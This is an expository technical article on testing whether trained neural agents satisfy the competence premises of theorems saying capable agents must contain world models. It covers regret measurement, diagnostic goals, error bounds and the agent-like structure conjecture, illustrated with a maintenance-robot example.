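# Testing whether trained neural agents satisfy robust-competence premises

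## The claim that competent agents must contain a world model

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve a goal. A world model is whatever inside the agent makes it possible to predict what its actions will do. Programmers build one into some agents by giving them a predictor and a planner that uses it. Many modern agents are instead neural networks trained to act well, with no world model built in. Whether such a network develops one anyway is an old dispute. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently just by sensing and reacting.

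In the past few years, several researchers have proved theorems that count against Brooks's view, at least in simple settings. The theorems show that if an agent does well enough on a wide enough range of goals, it must carry a certain kind of information about its world. The formal condition on the agent's behaviour is the competence premise, and the information it must carry is the predicted structure. A more ambitious claim, the still unproved agent-like structure conjecture, holds that robustly successful behaviour implies a particular sort of internal machinery, including a world model and a search process. People who work on AI safety care about both the theorems and the conjecture because they would let us infer from observable behaviour what machinery will drive a system in untested situations.

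### A robot with two ways to succeed

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain their terms with the example of a maintenance robot faced with a broken machine. The robot succeeds if it either repairs the machine or finds an engineer and raises the alarm. The repair is a fixed sequence of actions, each of which must have the right result before the next one begins.

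The robot's environment consists of a set of states (where the robot stands, which panel is open), a set of actions, and a transition model P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The policy is the rule that chooses the robot's next action based on its goal and what it has seen so far. Goal depth is the number of sub-goals the robot must achieve in order. A three-step repair has depth three, and fetching the engineer has depth one. An either-or goal has the depth of its longer branch, so the whole task has depth three.

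Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an approximation of the transition model whose error stays within a known bound. This is narrower than some uses of the term, which would include a robot's representation of the current state of the world, such as which panel is open. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, a world model must also represent what would probably happen if the robot pulled the panel off.

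Regret measures how far the robot falls short of the best possible policy. Suppose each of the three repair steps works with probability 0.9, the robot finds an engineer with probability 0.6, and it has time for only one of the two plans. The repair then succeeds with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. A robot that always goes for the engineer succeeds with probability 0.6, which is 82% of the best achievable figure, so its regret δ is about 0.18. Because regret is relative to the best achievable figure, a robot that succeeds 30% of the time has zero regret in a factory where no policy could do better.

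If each repair step instead works with probability 0.8, the repair succeeds only 51% of the time and the engineer is the better choice. The two plans tie at a step probability of about 0.84. An onlooker who knows that the robot has zero regret, and knows the odds of finding an engineer, can therefore tell from the robot's first move on which side of 0.84 the step probability lies. Other goals with other alternatives would narrow the range further. A diagnostic goal is an either-or goal of this kind, where the agent's first action reveals which of two outcomes it treats as more likely. The theorem of Richens and colleagues relies on posing many such goals. The first move is less informative if the robot may have some regret. At a step probability of 0.8, a robot that attempts the repair anyway has a regret of only 0.15. An onlooker who knew only that regret was below 0.2 could therefore conclude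 from an attempted repair only that the step probability was above about 0.78.

A competence premise covers a set of goals, and it matters a good deal whether it limits average regret across them or worst-case regret. A robot that performs ninety-nine jobs perfectly and always fails the hundredth has an average regret of 0.01 and a worst-case regret of 1.

### The agent-like structure conjecture

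Earlier claims of this kind have gone beyond what was proved. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the Good Regulator theorem, which many readers took to show that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem establishes only that a certain kind of optimal controller has a deterministic policy. They note that this policy could take the same action in every state, and few people would call such a policy a model.

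John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) sets out what a more satisfying result would have to show. It starts from a wording by Thomas Kwa, who had offered $5,000 for a precise theorem with a proof, or for a disproof together with a proof of some weaker statement. The premise is about a system's behaviour, which must steer distant parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states. For the robot, that means the machine across the factory ends up running rather than in some other condition. Wentworth added the word "robustly" to Kwa's version. The word matters because of cases like one reader's proposed counterexample, in which someone sets a computer to release a ready-made hacking tool. The tool will take over thousands of distant machines, although the computer has no model and makes no plans. Another reader answered that this steering lasts only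 until somebody patches the flaw, so it is not robust.

The conclusion is that the system contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system grows larger or optimises harder. Wentworth defines a search process as a part that takes in a problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. This part need not list every option. The world model is a part that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries, though Wentworth does not specify what form the queries take. He requires each part to be mostly isolated from the rest of the system, with information passing only through its proper inputs and outputs (random noise aside). He gives "no credit" for a proof that the system merely behaves as if it had such parts.

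Alex Altair, who has worked on making the conjecture precise, adds a third part, a representation of what the agent values. He also suggests a form the theorem could take. It would start with a varied class of environments and a class of policies, then exclude every policy that falls too far short of ideal performance across the environments or whose description is too long. The hope is that the remaining policies must have at least some minimum degree of agent-like structure, and that this minimum rises as the performance requirement gets stricter and the trial gets longer. The environments need to be varied because simple rules can solve narrow problems. For example, keeping to the left-hand wall will get anyone out of any maze that has no loops. But "degree of agent-like structure" has no agreed definition, so there is not yet an exact statement to prove or refute.

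### Lookup tables and entangled planners

The standard difficulty for this claim is the giant lookup table, which lists every sequence of observations a robot might receive and, for each one, the action a superb planner would choose. A robot that reads its actions off this table behaves exactly as well as the planner, but it has no search process and contains no model that anything could query.

Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, points out that no finite set of tests can exclude a lookup table, because the table could contain exactly the cases tested. But a table must grow with every row, while a program that computes the function stays the same length however many inputs one tries, so program size can distinguish them. Harwood calculates the smallest possible table, allowing for the best compression of its entries. If the inputs and outputs make up M distinct entries, the table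 takes up at least M log₂ M bits, so any shorter program that passes all the tests is not a lookup table.

The bound is sound but weak. Harwood's example has one hundred test strings, each a billion bits long, with outputs of the same length. The full table would need 200 billion bits, but the bound for 200 distinct entries is only about 1,500 bits. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 16 billion bits in which to store a table, so a tester relying on length alone would need hundreds of millions of distinct cases. The argument also excludes only pure tables. A program might first reduce a number to its last digit and then look up that digit's square in a ten-row list. Harwood counts this as genuine computation because a fixed-length program gets every input right. One of his readers remarked that almost all real programs are mixtures of this kind, and trained networks may well be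 too.

Harwood argues that the difference between a table and a program that computes the right action matters because their behaviour is the same only where somebody has checked. Outside its rows, the table may do anything, whereas the program will still compute the right action. This is also why testers favour held-out tasks, which they keep out of training. Another reply to the difficulty is that perhaps the only practical way to write such a table is to have something agent-like search for the right entries. That may be true, but for a trained network it would place the agent-like structure in the training process, which doesn't help someone who wants to know about the network.

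Alex Flint raised a different objection in a comment on Wentworth's post. Suppose an agent has separate parts for modelling and planning, and both work by gradient descent (repeated small adjustments in whatever direction improves a score). Flint describes a second agent that reaches the same plan without this division. It starts with some initial plan, then repeatedly samples a number of possible world models, scores each by how well it meets the modelling objective, and adjusts the plan a little for each one, giving more weight to the models with better scores. In the robot's case, the samples would be guesses about how often each repair step works, and the scores would reflect how well each guess fits the robot's experience. The plan should converge to the one the divided agent would have found. But the robot's memory never contains its overall beliefs about the repair, and a person with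 only the machine code might be unable to tell which operations were modelling and which were planning.

Another reader asked whether the modelling had simply moved elsewhere. The suggestion has some merit, since the procedure does generate and score models before discarding them, but Flint's agent has no lasting, separable part that serves as a model. His objection therefore bears on Wentworth's conclusion and hardly at all on the weaker claim that the agent's choices reflect how its world works. Flint conceded that his version generally needs more computation, and he thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version must separate modelling from planning. An example from the same discussion suggests why that might be so. A computer builds robots each day by copying the previous day's best performers, and it is hard to say where the model or the planning is. To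 speed up the process, its owners have it learn to predict how a robot design will perform and search for designs with good predictions. The system now has a clear model and a clear search, both introduced for efficiency. If this generalises, the conjecture needs a premise about how much computation the agent uses as well as one about competence.

### Three conclusions that sound alike

"The agent contains a world model" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that someone could compute a transition model from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues have proved this for agents that meet their premise in fully observed environments with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's architecture, so it also covers a lookup table that meets the premise. Someone could recover the transition probabilities by querying the table with enough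 diagnostic goals, even though no part of the table predicts anything. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that a model exists in the policy, but have not shown that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

Their result depends on the range of goals, because a policy that is optimal for a single reward can reveal very little about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much such a policy reveals in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, each policy is optimal in an equal share of them, so learning which policy is optimal conveys exactly n log m bits. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full transition model of the same environment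 has 1,900 independent probabilities.

A second meaning is that the agent's memory carries certain information. This matters when the robot cannot see everything. Suppose it heard in the morning that the engineer was off sick. In the afternoon its camera shows the same corridor as on any other day, but the right choice is different. A robot with low regret on such tasks must have a memory that differs between that day and an ordinary one. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a general version of this, using goals that amount to bets on what the agent will observe next. Low average regret limits how far the memory can merge histories that call for opposite bets. The result does not specify what form the memory takes. It also covers only distinctions that the bets test, and Nayebi notes that no theorem can force an agent to draw distinctions its goals never test.

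The third meaning, Wentworth's, is that the network has distinct parts for modelling and for search. This is still an unproved conjecture. Nayebi comes nearest, with a result that tasks which fall into separate blocks favour a corresponding modularity in the agent's information, but the structures he derives do not include a search process. Harwood and colleagues describe the question of whether good performance requires a world model as one component of the agent-like structure problem, and they make no claim about the form the model must take. Even a proof about the network's internal parts would not satisfy Wentworth if it assumed that the agent observes its whole environment, because he wants a framework that could describe the everyday world, where much is hidden.

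### What an experiment can settle

No experiment can refute a proved theorem. If a transition model extracted from a trained robot is less accurate than the theorem allows, then the robot's regret was higher than believed, the environment broke one of the assumptions (perhaps the odds of a successful repair drifted as the tools wore out), or the extraction contained a mistake. In the first two cases, the theorem does not apply to this robot. That can be worth knowing, since people tend to cite such theorems about systems whose regret nobody has measured. A single goal on which the agent does too badly is enough to disprove a premise about worst-case regret.

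Experiments can also show that a conclusion is weaker than it sounds. An extracted model might be accurate even though nothing inside the network functions as a model, so that no change to the network's internal state alters its behaviour the way a changed belief would. The theorem would still be true, but it would be wrong to read it as a claim about the network's inner workings.

The conjecture is the only claim here that evidence could overturn, though perhaps not easily. A robustly competent network that demonstrably had no separable model or search would be a counterexample to a strict version. But the conclusion is only "very likely", and Wentworth sets a higher bar for disproof than for proof: a proof may use any framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a disproof must rule out all such frameworks. A defender could also reasonably suspect that the premise was missing another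 condition, much as it was missing "robustly". If the conjecture gains a new condition after each failure, no experiment can refute it, so a fair test requires fixing the exact version in advance, including what would count as a separate part. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that this sort of question has an objective answer, because behavioural measures depend on the chosen formal model and internal measures depend on the assumption that goals correspond to distinct states of the network.

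A researcher may train a probe, a small classifier that reads some quantity from a network's internal activations, and find what looks like a good world model, but this does not show that the network meets any competence premise. As Richens and colleagues observe, an agent can learn a model of its world and still fail at its goals because it plans badly. Anyone testing the link between competence and internal structure therefore has to measure the two separately, in the same system.

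## Choosing the competence premise and its prediction

Before measuring anything, someone testing a theorem about competent agents must specify its premise and its prediction. The premise needs an environment, a set of goals, a maximum depth and a limit on regret. The prediction needs a structure to look for and a tolerance, since no trained network will represent probabilities exactly. The theorem of Richens and colleagues relates these quantities in one inequality, and most later results relax one of its conditions.

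### The environment and the goals

Richens and colleagues require a fully observed environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. Every state must be reachable from every other through some sequence of actions. The agent's policy must also be deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. These conditions rule out many workshops. If a bolt can shear off permanently, no action restores the intact machine, and the reachability condition fails. A robot arm that can stop at any angle has infinitely many states unless the tester rounds the angles.

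Each goal is written in a fragment of linear temporal logic, a notation for claims about the order of events. A basic goal specifies a set of states, or of states paired with actions, and whether the agent must reach one of them now, at the next step, or eventually. Basic goals combine into sequences and either-or goals like the maintenance robot's. A "next" goal allows only one try, so if the robot turns the bolt and the bolt has not moved one step later, that sequence fails. "Eventually" has no deadline, so a robot that takes a year to reach the engineer succeeds as fully as one that goes straight to her.

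The competence premise is that, for every goal ψ of depth at most n,

P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy achieves ψ).

The premise requires a single δ to hold for every goal, including the one on which the agent does worst. Cifuentes (2026) calculates in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so nobody could check the premise as stated.

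The proof needs far fewer goals. Suppose a tester wants to know the probability that turning a stuck bolt loosens it. The tester gives the robot a diagnostic goal with two branches. The robot can press a green button and then turn the bolt 50 times with at most 25 successes, or press a red button and then turn the bolt 50 times with more than 25. Between attempts it returns to the starting state, which the reachability condition guarantees it can do. The best chance of success on either branch therefore depends only on the bolt and is given by the binomial distribution. The tester can repeat the query with other thresholds and estimate the probability from the robot's choices of button (a later section gives the procedure). Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for turning the bolt and one for the result, and the button adds another, so a goal with N attempts has depth n = 2N + 1, or 101 for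 50 attempts.

Nayebi puts the number of diagnostic goals on the order of n × |A| × |S|², where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 20 states, 5 actions and n = 50 thresholds, that is 100,000 goals, few enough for a computer to go through them all. A maze of 625 cells with the same n and number of actions would need nearly 100 million. Since the proof uses only these goals, a tester should write the premise as a bound over them. This is easier to satisfy than a bound over all goals of depth n, and the same conclusion follows.

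### How accurate the model must be

Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues covers any agent that meets the premise with n greater than 1. From its policy, one can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a bolt that loosens half the time and goals of depth 101, the quantity under the root is 0.5/90 when δ = 0.1, so the error is at most about 0.075. When δ = 0.9, the quantity is 0.5/10 and the error is at most about 0.22, so a recovered value between 0.28 and 0.72 would be consistent with the theorem. That prediction is loose, but it is surprising that the theorem gives any prediction for an agent that may fall 90% short of the best achievable success rate.

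A worst-case δ of 0.9 is stricter than it looks. When the threshold is 10, a robot that bets on "at most 10 successes" has about one chance in 84,000 of succeeding, while the other branch is almost certain to succeed. The premise forbids that bet because its regret would be about 0.99999. By the binomial distribution, the premise allows either choice only at thresholds from 20 to 29, where the less likely branch is at least a tenth as likely to succeed as the other. At every other threshold, the robot must choose the likelier branch. Its choices therefore show that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, and in this case the guarantee in Theorem 1 is about twice as loose as necessary.

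The error bound shrinks slowly with depth. For the same bolt, it reaches 0.01 at a depth of about 5,600 when δ = 0.1 and about 50,000 when δ = 0.9. When δ is small and n is large, a better rate holds, with an error that shrinks like δ/√n plus 1/n. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. The robot may therefore treat a one-in-a-hundred breakage as impossible and still meet the premise, so its absence from the recovered model does not count against the prediction. The tolerance for each transition should come from the inequality.

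Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that sufficiently deep goals make the premise false for any deterministic agent that is not optimal and whose actions depend only on its goal and the current state. For any δ below 1, some goal is deep enough to push such an agent's regret above δ. Roughly speaking, this happens because small shortfalls multiply. A robot that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on one sub-goal, and has to achieve that sub-goal 22 times running, achieves less than 10% of the best possible rate overall. A tester therefore has to fix n along with δ, rather than try to sharpen the prediction with ever deeper goals.

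The predicted structure also amounts to less than an understanding of the machine. Richens and colleagues note that a transition model generally does not settle how two variables within the same state affect each other. If the machine's temperature and its warning lamp change together, the transition probabilities are usually consistent with either one affecting the other. Nayebi shows that even an exact model does not settle counterfactuals, such as whether a bolt that stayed stuck on this occasion would have come loose with a different tool. A tester who looks for either kind of knowledge is testing for something the premise does not imply.

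### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

At n = 1 the denominator in the bound is zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A different proof would not remove this limitation. In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every goal it must achieve one step after its first action, its policy puts no limit on any transition probability.

Such a policy specifies only the best action for each state and each set of target states. If all actions in an environment have the same effects, every choice is a tie, so any list of best actions is correct, and the transition probability in question could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent's choices give some information about how actions compare. For example, we can infer from them that turning the bolt clockwise is at least as likely to free it as turning it anticlockwise, but not whether the success rates are 0.9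 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01.

This restricts which benchmarks can supply a premise. To invoke Theorem 1, a tester needs tasks in which the agent commits to a series of steps with uncertain results. If a network only answered one-step problems, even thousands of them perfectly, the theorem would imply nothing about what the network contains, though it may still have a model.

### Agents that act at random or cannot see everything

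Many trained networks output a probability for each action and then sample one. Cifuentes extends the theorem to these stochastic policies, provided that δ is below one half. Without this limit, the theorem would have to cover a robot that picks a button at random and then carries out that branch as well as possible. Because the two branches' chances of success add up to 1, this robot succeeds half the time on every diagnostic goal. Its regret never exceeds 0.5, yet its choices carry no information about the bolt. A deterministic robot cannot randomize in this way, which is why the original theorem holds even at δ = 0.9.

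With N attempts, and with L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error for a stochastic agent is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

For the fifty-fifty bolt and 50 attempts, this comes to about 0.12 at δ = 0.1 (0.075 for a deterministic agent) and about 0.18 at δ = 0.4. The tester has to record the network's probability of pressing each button, not just a single observed press. The tester could instead switch off sampling so that the network always takes its most probable action, but that makes a different agent, and the tester would have to measure its regret again.

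Cifuentes then proves the same bound for agents that cannot see the whole state. The result seems implausibly strong, because the choices of a near-optimal agent reveal the transition probabilities even when all states look identical to it. He explains this by the lack of a deadline. Only the robot's first choice requires knowledge. After pressing the button, it can move at random until it has turned the bolt 50 times, without knowing where it is or noticing that it has achieved the goal.

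He also notes that an optimal agent would not need to know the hidden dynamics if its goals concerned its observations instead of the true states, and that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. Most real tasks have a time limit, so a tester should be wary of citing this version for them. Nayebi handles hidden states through bets on future observations, and his conclusions about memory belong with the evidence on internal states.

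### Goals that a network can take in

The threshold goal "at most 25 successes in 50 attempts" is shorthand for more than 600 trillion sequences of outcomes joined by "or", too many for any network to take as input. Cifuentes shows that goals need only two alternatives, some number of successes in a row or some number of failures in a row. An agent that is optimal on such goals lets us estimate each probability with an error that shrinks like (log N)/N. The same rate holds for any δ below one half if the goals are about three times as deep.

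These goals are hard to score. The chance of 50 successes in a row with the fifty-fifty bolt is about one in 10¹⁵, so no feasible number of trial runs would show whether the agent's success rate is near the best possible. The tester would have to calculate regret from known transition probabilities instead. With threshold goals, the better branch always has at least an even chance of success, so trial runs can measure regret directly.

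### Competence on average, or only in places

Real networks usually fail somewhere, and a single bad failure breaks a worst-case premise. In his theorem for fully observed environments, Nayebi assumes only that average regret over the diagnostic goals is at most δ̄, with equal weight on every transition and threshold. He allows stochastic policies too. The mean error across all transitions is then at most

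t/√N + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/N,

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The tester may choose any γ between 0 and 0.5. It marks how far from a coin toss a bet must be before the proof relies on the agent getting it right, and a larger γ makes the second term smaller and the first term larger. With 50 attempts and δ̄ = 0.1, the best choice of γ gives about 0.39 before the final term. More attempts do nothing for the regret term. Because c is always below 1, the guaranteed error never falls below the average regret itself.

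Whether an error of 0.1 is tolerable depends on the number of states. With 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so the average transition probability is 0.05. A robot that always bets on "at most k successes", whatever the goal, is usually right because most transitions are rare or impossible, and its average regret is less than 0.05. The model recovered from its choices sets every probability to zero, yet its mean error is only 0.05. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it means the theorem is informative only when average regret is well below one divided by the number of states.

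For hidden states, Nayebi rules out lopsided tests by requiring a minimum share of confident bets on each side, and a tester could impose the same condition here. Lu and colleagues get a similar effect in their experiments by averaging only over transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95.

Another option is to keep the worst-case limit and apply it to fewer transitions. Lu and colleagues do this one transition at a time, for a deterministic agent with regret δ below one half on goals that isolate that transition. The error is at most

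1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For the fifty-fifty bolt with 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, the new bound is about 0.044, compared with 0.075 for the original. Its second term does not shrink with more attempts, so the original bound is tighter beyond about 250 attempts. The approach suits an agent that can reliably unlock a particular door but knows little about the rest of the maze.

This procedure has a weakness as a test of necessity because it selects transitions by checking whether the true probability lies within the range implied by the agent's choices. The recovered values are then accurate largely because of that selection, so their accuracy is not separate evidence that competence required a model. Lu and colleagues offer the procedure as an audit of where an agent is reliable, and the objection hardly matters for that purpose.

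Richens and colleagues describe another premise, that the agent has low regret relative to its own model of the world, whether or not that model is accurate. The same inequality limits the error in recovering the agent's beliefs. But an agent must have a model to meet this premise, so the premise cannot be used to test whether competence requires one.

### What each premise requires of the tester

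*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that in the theorem of Richens and colleagues and its forerunners, the agent receives an explicit label for its task or domain, and one recovers the world model by querying the agent with different labels. The relaxations above also give the agent its goal as an input. A network trained on a single reward has no such input, so the tester cannot vary its goal. A language model receives goals in words, but it may misread them, and the tester will record the misreading as regret.

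Every row of the table assumes this explicit goal, along with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and a route from any state to any other. Software can violate these conditions as easily as machinery can. Transition probabilities change when a website changes its layout, and an agent that has sent an email can't return to the state before it was sent. The last column lists other ways each premise can fail.

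| Premise | What the tester measures | What a real network or environment may break |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues: worst-case regret, deterministic policy | Regret on every diagnostic goal at a fixed depth; the first action on each | The network samples its actions; it fails one goal completely; some of the state is hidden |
| Cifuentes: worst-case regret below 0.5, stochastic policy | The same regret; the probability of each first action | Regret reaches 0.5 on a single goal; some of the state is hidden |
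| Cifuentes: the same premise with hidden states | Regret on goals about true states, which only the tester can see | Tasks have deadlines; goals concern what the agent observes |
| Cifuentes: goals with two alternatives, deterministic policy | Regret calculated from known transition probabilities | The network samples its actions; nobody knows the true probabilities; some of the state is hidden |
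| Nayebi: average regret, stochastic policy | Mean regret over all diagnostic goals; the probability of each first action | Some of the state is hidden; rare transitions dominate the average |
| Lu and colleagues: worst-case regret below 0.5 for one transition | Regret on goals for that transition; its true probability, or a good estimate | The network samples its actions; nobody knows the true probability; some of the state is hidden |

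### Fixing the verdicts before the test

The prediction needs as much care as the premise. If the prediction is only that someone can compute a transition model from the policy, there is little left to test, because the same diagnostic goals establish low regret and yield the model.

A prediction has to concern the inside of the network to have a real chance of failing. Richens and colleagues observe that the policy is a function of the network's activations, so the activations must encode the model somehow. The tester has to specify the form of that encoding, and might predict that a simple probe can read the bolt's chance of loosening to within 0.1, or that altering the representation of that chance will change which button the robot presses. The claim under test is then that any agent that meets the premise has the predicted structure, and there are four possible outcomes.

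| | Structure found | Structure not found |
|---|---|---|
| **Premise met** | Supports the claim for agents of this kind | Counts against the claim, if the test was able to find the structure |
| **Premise not met** | Does not confirm necessity | Leaves the claim untested |

Only a competent agent that lacks the structure contradicts the claim, and failing to find the structure does not always show that an agent lacks it. The probe may be too simple, or the tester may have applied it to the wrong layer. The network might also store the log odds of an event when the probe can read only its probability. A tester can guard against these errors with a positive control, a similar network known to contain a transition model, perhaps because its designers trained part of it to predict the next state. If the test misses the model there, failing to find one elsewhere is very weak evidence that it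 is absent. The tolerance also matters, because when the premise guarantees an error of at most 0.22, a test that demands 0.05 could reject an agent whose model is as accurate as the theorem requires.

If the agent fails the premise, the claim predicts nothing about it. Suppose the limit on regret was 0.9, the agent's regret on one diagnostic goal was 0.95, and the probe found no model. This would not support the claim, because someone who thought that competent networks run on rules of thumb would also expect an incompetent agent to lack a model. Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions on which an agent does badly, because the cause might be either a mistaken model or faulty planning.

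The claim is that competent agents need a model, so finding one in an incompetent agent neither refutes nor confirms it. Such an agent shows only that training can produce a model without the skill to use it. The finding may even weaken the evidence from competent agents. If networks trained on the same data acquire the model whether or not they learn to act well, competence may have nothing to do with why the successful ones have it. This is a good reason to run the same probe on networks that failed.

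A model inferred from an incompetent agent's behaviour is also suspect. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent exceeds the regret limit on every goal in a set, it is possible to construct a false environment in which the same policy would stay within the limit. A model fitted on the assumption that the agent is competent may therefore be coherent but wrong.

"Premise met" also needs a definition. In a 20-state environment, the tester can check every diagnostic goal. In a larger one, the tester can report only that a search of a certain size found no violation, and should fix that size beforehand. The tester should also fix δ beforehand. An agent with a worst-case regret of 0.12 meets the premise at δ = 0.2 but fails it at δ = 0.1, so a tester who sets δ after seeing the probe's results can move a network that doesn't fit the claim into a row where it does.

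## Measuring how far an agent falls short of the best possible

To calculate regret on a goal, a tester needs the agent's success rate and the highest success rate any policy could achieve. The tester can measure the agent's rate by running it, but the highest achievable rate is usually unknown, and the choice of a substitute for it can change the calculated regret more than anything else in the measurement.

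Suppose the maintenance robot has to get a stopped machine running before the shift ends. It succeeds in 72% of its runs, and the best possible policy would succeed in 80%. Its regret is 1 − 0.72/0.80 = 0.1. A full measurement repeats this for many goals:

1. List the goals, the starting states and any time limit. Cifuentes states the premise for every starting state, so a goal with 20 possible starts counts as 20 tests. If the list is too long to test in full, fix a rule for drawing from it at random.
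2. Find the best achievable success probability for each test, or bounds on it. Set aside any goal that no policy can achieve, because its regret would involve dividing by zero.
3. Run the agent a fixed number of times on each goal, with the same settings that the later tests for a world model will use.
4. Compute the regret on each goal.
5. Report how regret is distributed across the goals, along with its average and its largest value.

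The theorems define regret as a share, but reinforcement learning researchers often define it as a difference, which would make the robot's regret 0.08. The two definitions can give very different values. If the best policy achieves a goal 5% of the time and the agent never does, the difference is only 0.05 but the share is 1.

### Finding the best achievable success rate

In a small environment with known transition probabilities, a planning program can calculate the optimum. The program has to track progress through the goal as well as the environment's state. With 50 attempts at a bolt, there are 1,326 possible combinations of attempts made and successes so far, so a 20-state environment becomes a planning problem with 26,520 states, which a computer can still solve easily.

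Richens and colleagues could compute regret exactly because they generated their 20-state test environment themselves. They gave their agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and set them goals of many depths. At every amount of experience and every depth, the agents had a regret of 1 on some goals, even where their average regret was no more than 0.04.

Planning programs can also be wrong. A common method, value iteration, starts by giving every unfinished state a success probability of 0. It then repeatedly updates each state's estimate using the estimates for the states that can follow it, and usually stops when an update changes very little. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, point out that this rule can produce arbitrarily large errors. Suppose a robot may retry a repair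 forever and each try has a 0.001 chance of working. The true optimum is 1, but the first update raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.001. A program set to stop when no estimate changes by more than 0.001 will stop there. Stopping early underestimates the optimum and therefore regret. Researchers have since developed versions of value iteration with guaranteed error limits.

When exact planning is impossible, the tester can solve an easier problem whose optimum is at least as high. Richens and colleagues do this in their proof by adding an imaginary action that immediately returns the agent to the state where it makes its next attempt. The extra action can't lower the optimum, because the agent can ignore it. In their setting it doesn't raise the optimum either, since the agent can always get back eventually and has no deadline. With a deadline, instant return would save time, and the easier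 problem's optimum would be too high. If that optimum were 90% for the stopped machine, the robot's regret would appear to be 0.2 instead of 0.1.

The crudest relaxation assumes that perfect success is possible. This works well when the tester knows that each task has a solution and that actions have predictable results. It fails when some tasks are impossible, because the agent then appears to have a regret of 1 on tasks where no agent could do better. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) saw this effect in *No Regrets*, while studying training methods that choose practice levels for an agent by estimating its regret on each one. Scoring levels by the agent's failure rate worked well when all the levels were solvable, but poorly on unfiltered levels because it favoured the impossible ones.

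A third option is to train a specialist on the one goal and use its success rate as the optimum. The specialist's true success rate can't exceed the best possible rate, so this makes regret look too small. If the specialist restarts the machine 75% of the time, the robot's apparent regret is 0.04. Training several specialists and keeping the best one gets closer to the optimum, but the tester should then measure that specialist again on new runs. Otherwise, lucky runs could push the reference above the true optimum, and the tester would no longer know whether the regret estimate was too low or too high.

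The specialist and the relaxed problem work well together. If the optimum lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound U, and the agent succeeds with probability V, then

1 − V/L ≤ δ ≤ 1 − V/U.

The robot's regret is between 0.04 and 0.2, so the robot meets a limit of 0.25 and violates a limit of 0.02. Whether it meets a limit of 0.1 is undecided, and more runs of the robot would not help, because the uncertainty is about the optimum.

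Human scores are harder to interpret because they bound regret only if the person has the same observations, actions and time as the agent. Such a person is just another policy, so their score is a lower bound on the optimum and makes regret look too small. If people restart the machine 60% of the time, the robot's apparent regret is −0.2, and a tester who rounds negative values up to zero would report a perfect agent. But people often have advantages. They may see the whole workshop when the robot has one camera, or know from experience what a grinding noise means. They might then succeed 95% of the time, more than any policy could using the robot's sensors, which would make the robot's regret look too large.

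The table applies each reference to the robot that succeeds 72% of the time, whose true regret is 0.1.

| Reference | Assumed optimum | Apparent regret | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planning | 80% | 0.10 | None, if the transition probabilities are right and the planner has converged |
| Relaxed problem | 90% | 0.20 | Regret looks too large, unless the relaxation changes nothing |
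| Trained specialist | 75% | 0.04 | Regret looks too small, unless the specialist is optimal |
| People under the same conditions | 60% | −0.20 | Regret looks too small |
| People with better information | 95% | 0.24 | Either direction is possible |

### Estimates that rely on the agent itself

The methods that Rutherford and colleagues examined need a regret estimate for every practice level, but computing the optimum for each one is infeasible, so they use quick substitutes. One takes the highest return the agent has obtained on a level as the optimum and subtracts the return that the agent's own network predicts. If the agent has never solved a level and expects to fail, both numbers are near zero, so the estimated regret is near zero even though the agent fails completely. Another substitute averages the amounts by which outcomes exceeded the network's predictions.

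To check these substitutes, the researchers collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The estimates were related to success rate rather than regret, so the methods were giving the agent a lot of practice on levels it had already mastered. The researchers suspect this happens because the network predicts its own returns poorly, since returns are hard to predict when the robot can sense only part of its surroundings.

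*TRACED* (2025) improves the second estimate by adding a term for errors in predicting transitions. With the right weight on this term, its theorem gives a tighter limit on the difference between estimated and true regret. But the limit still includes a constant for all other sources of error, and the right weight depends on quantities that a tester would rarely know. Such estimates may be good enough for choosing practice levels, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether an agent meets a competence premise, partly because they depend on the predictions of the network under test.

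### Goals whose optimum is easy to calculate

Threshold goals, such as the bet on whether the bolt will loosen more than 25 times in 50 turns, avoid most of these difficulties. If the best chance on one branch is F, the best chance on the other is 1 − F, so the larger is at least one half. The tester can calculate this larger chance from a single transition probability, without a planner.

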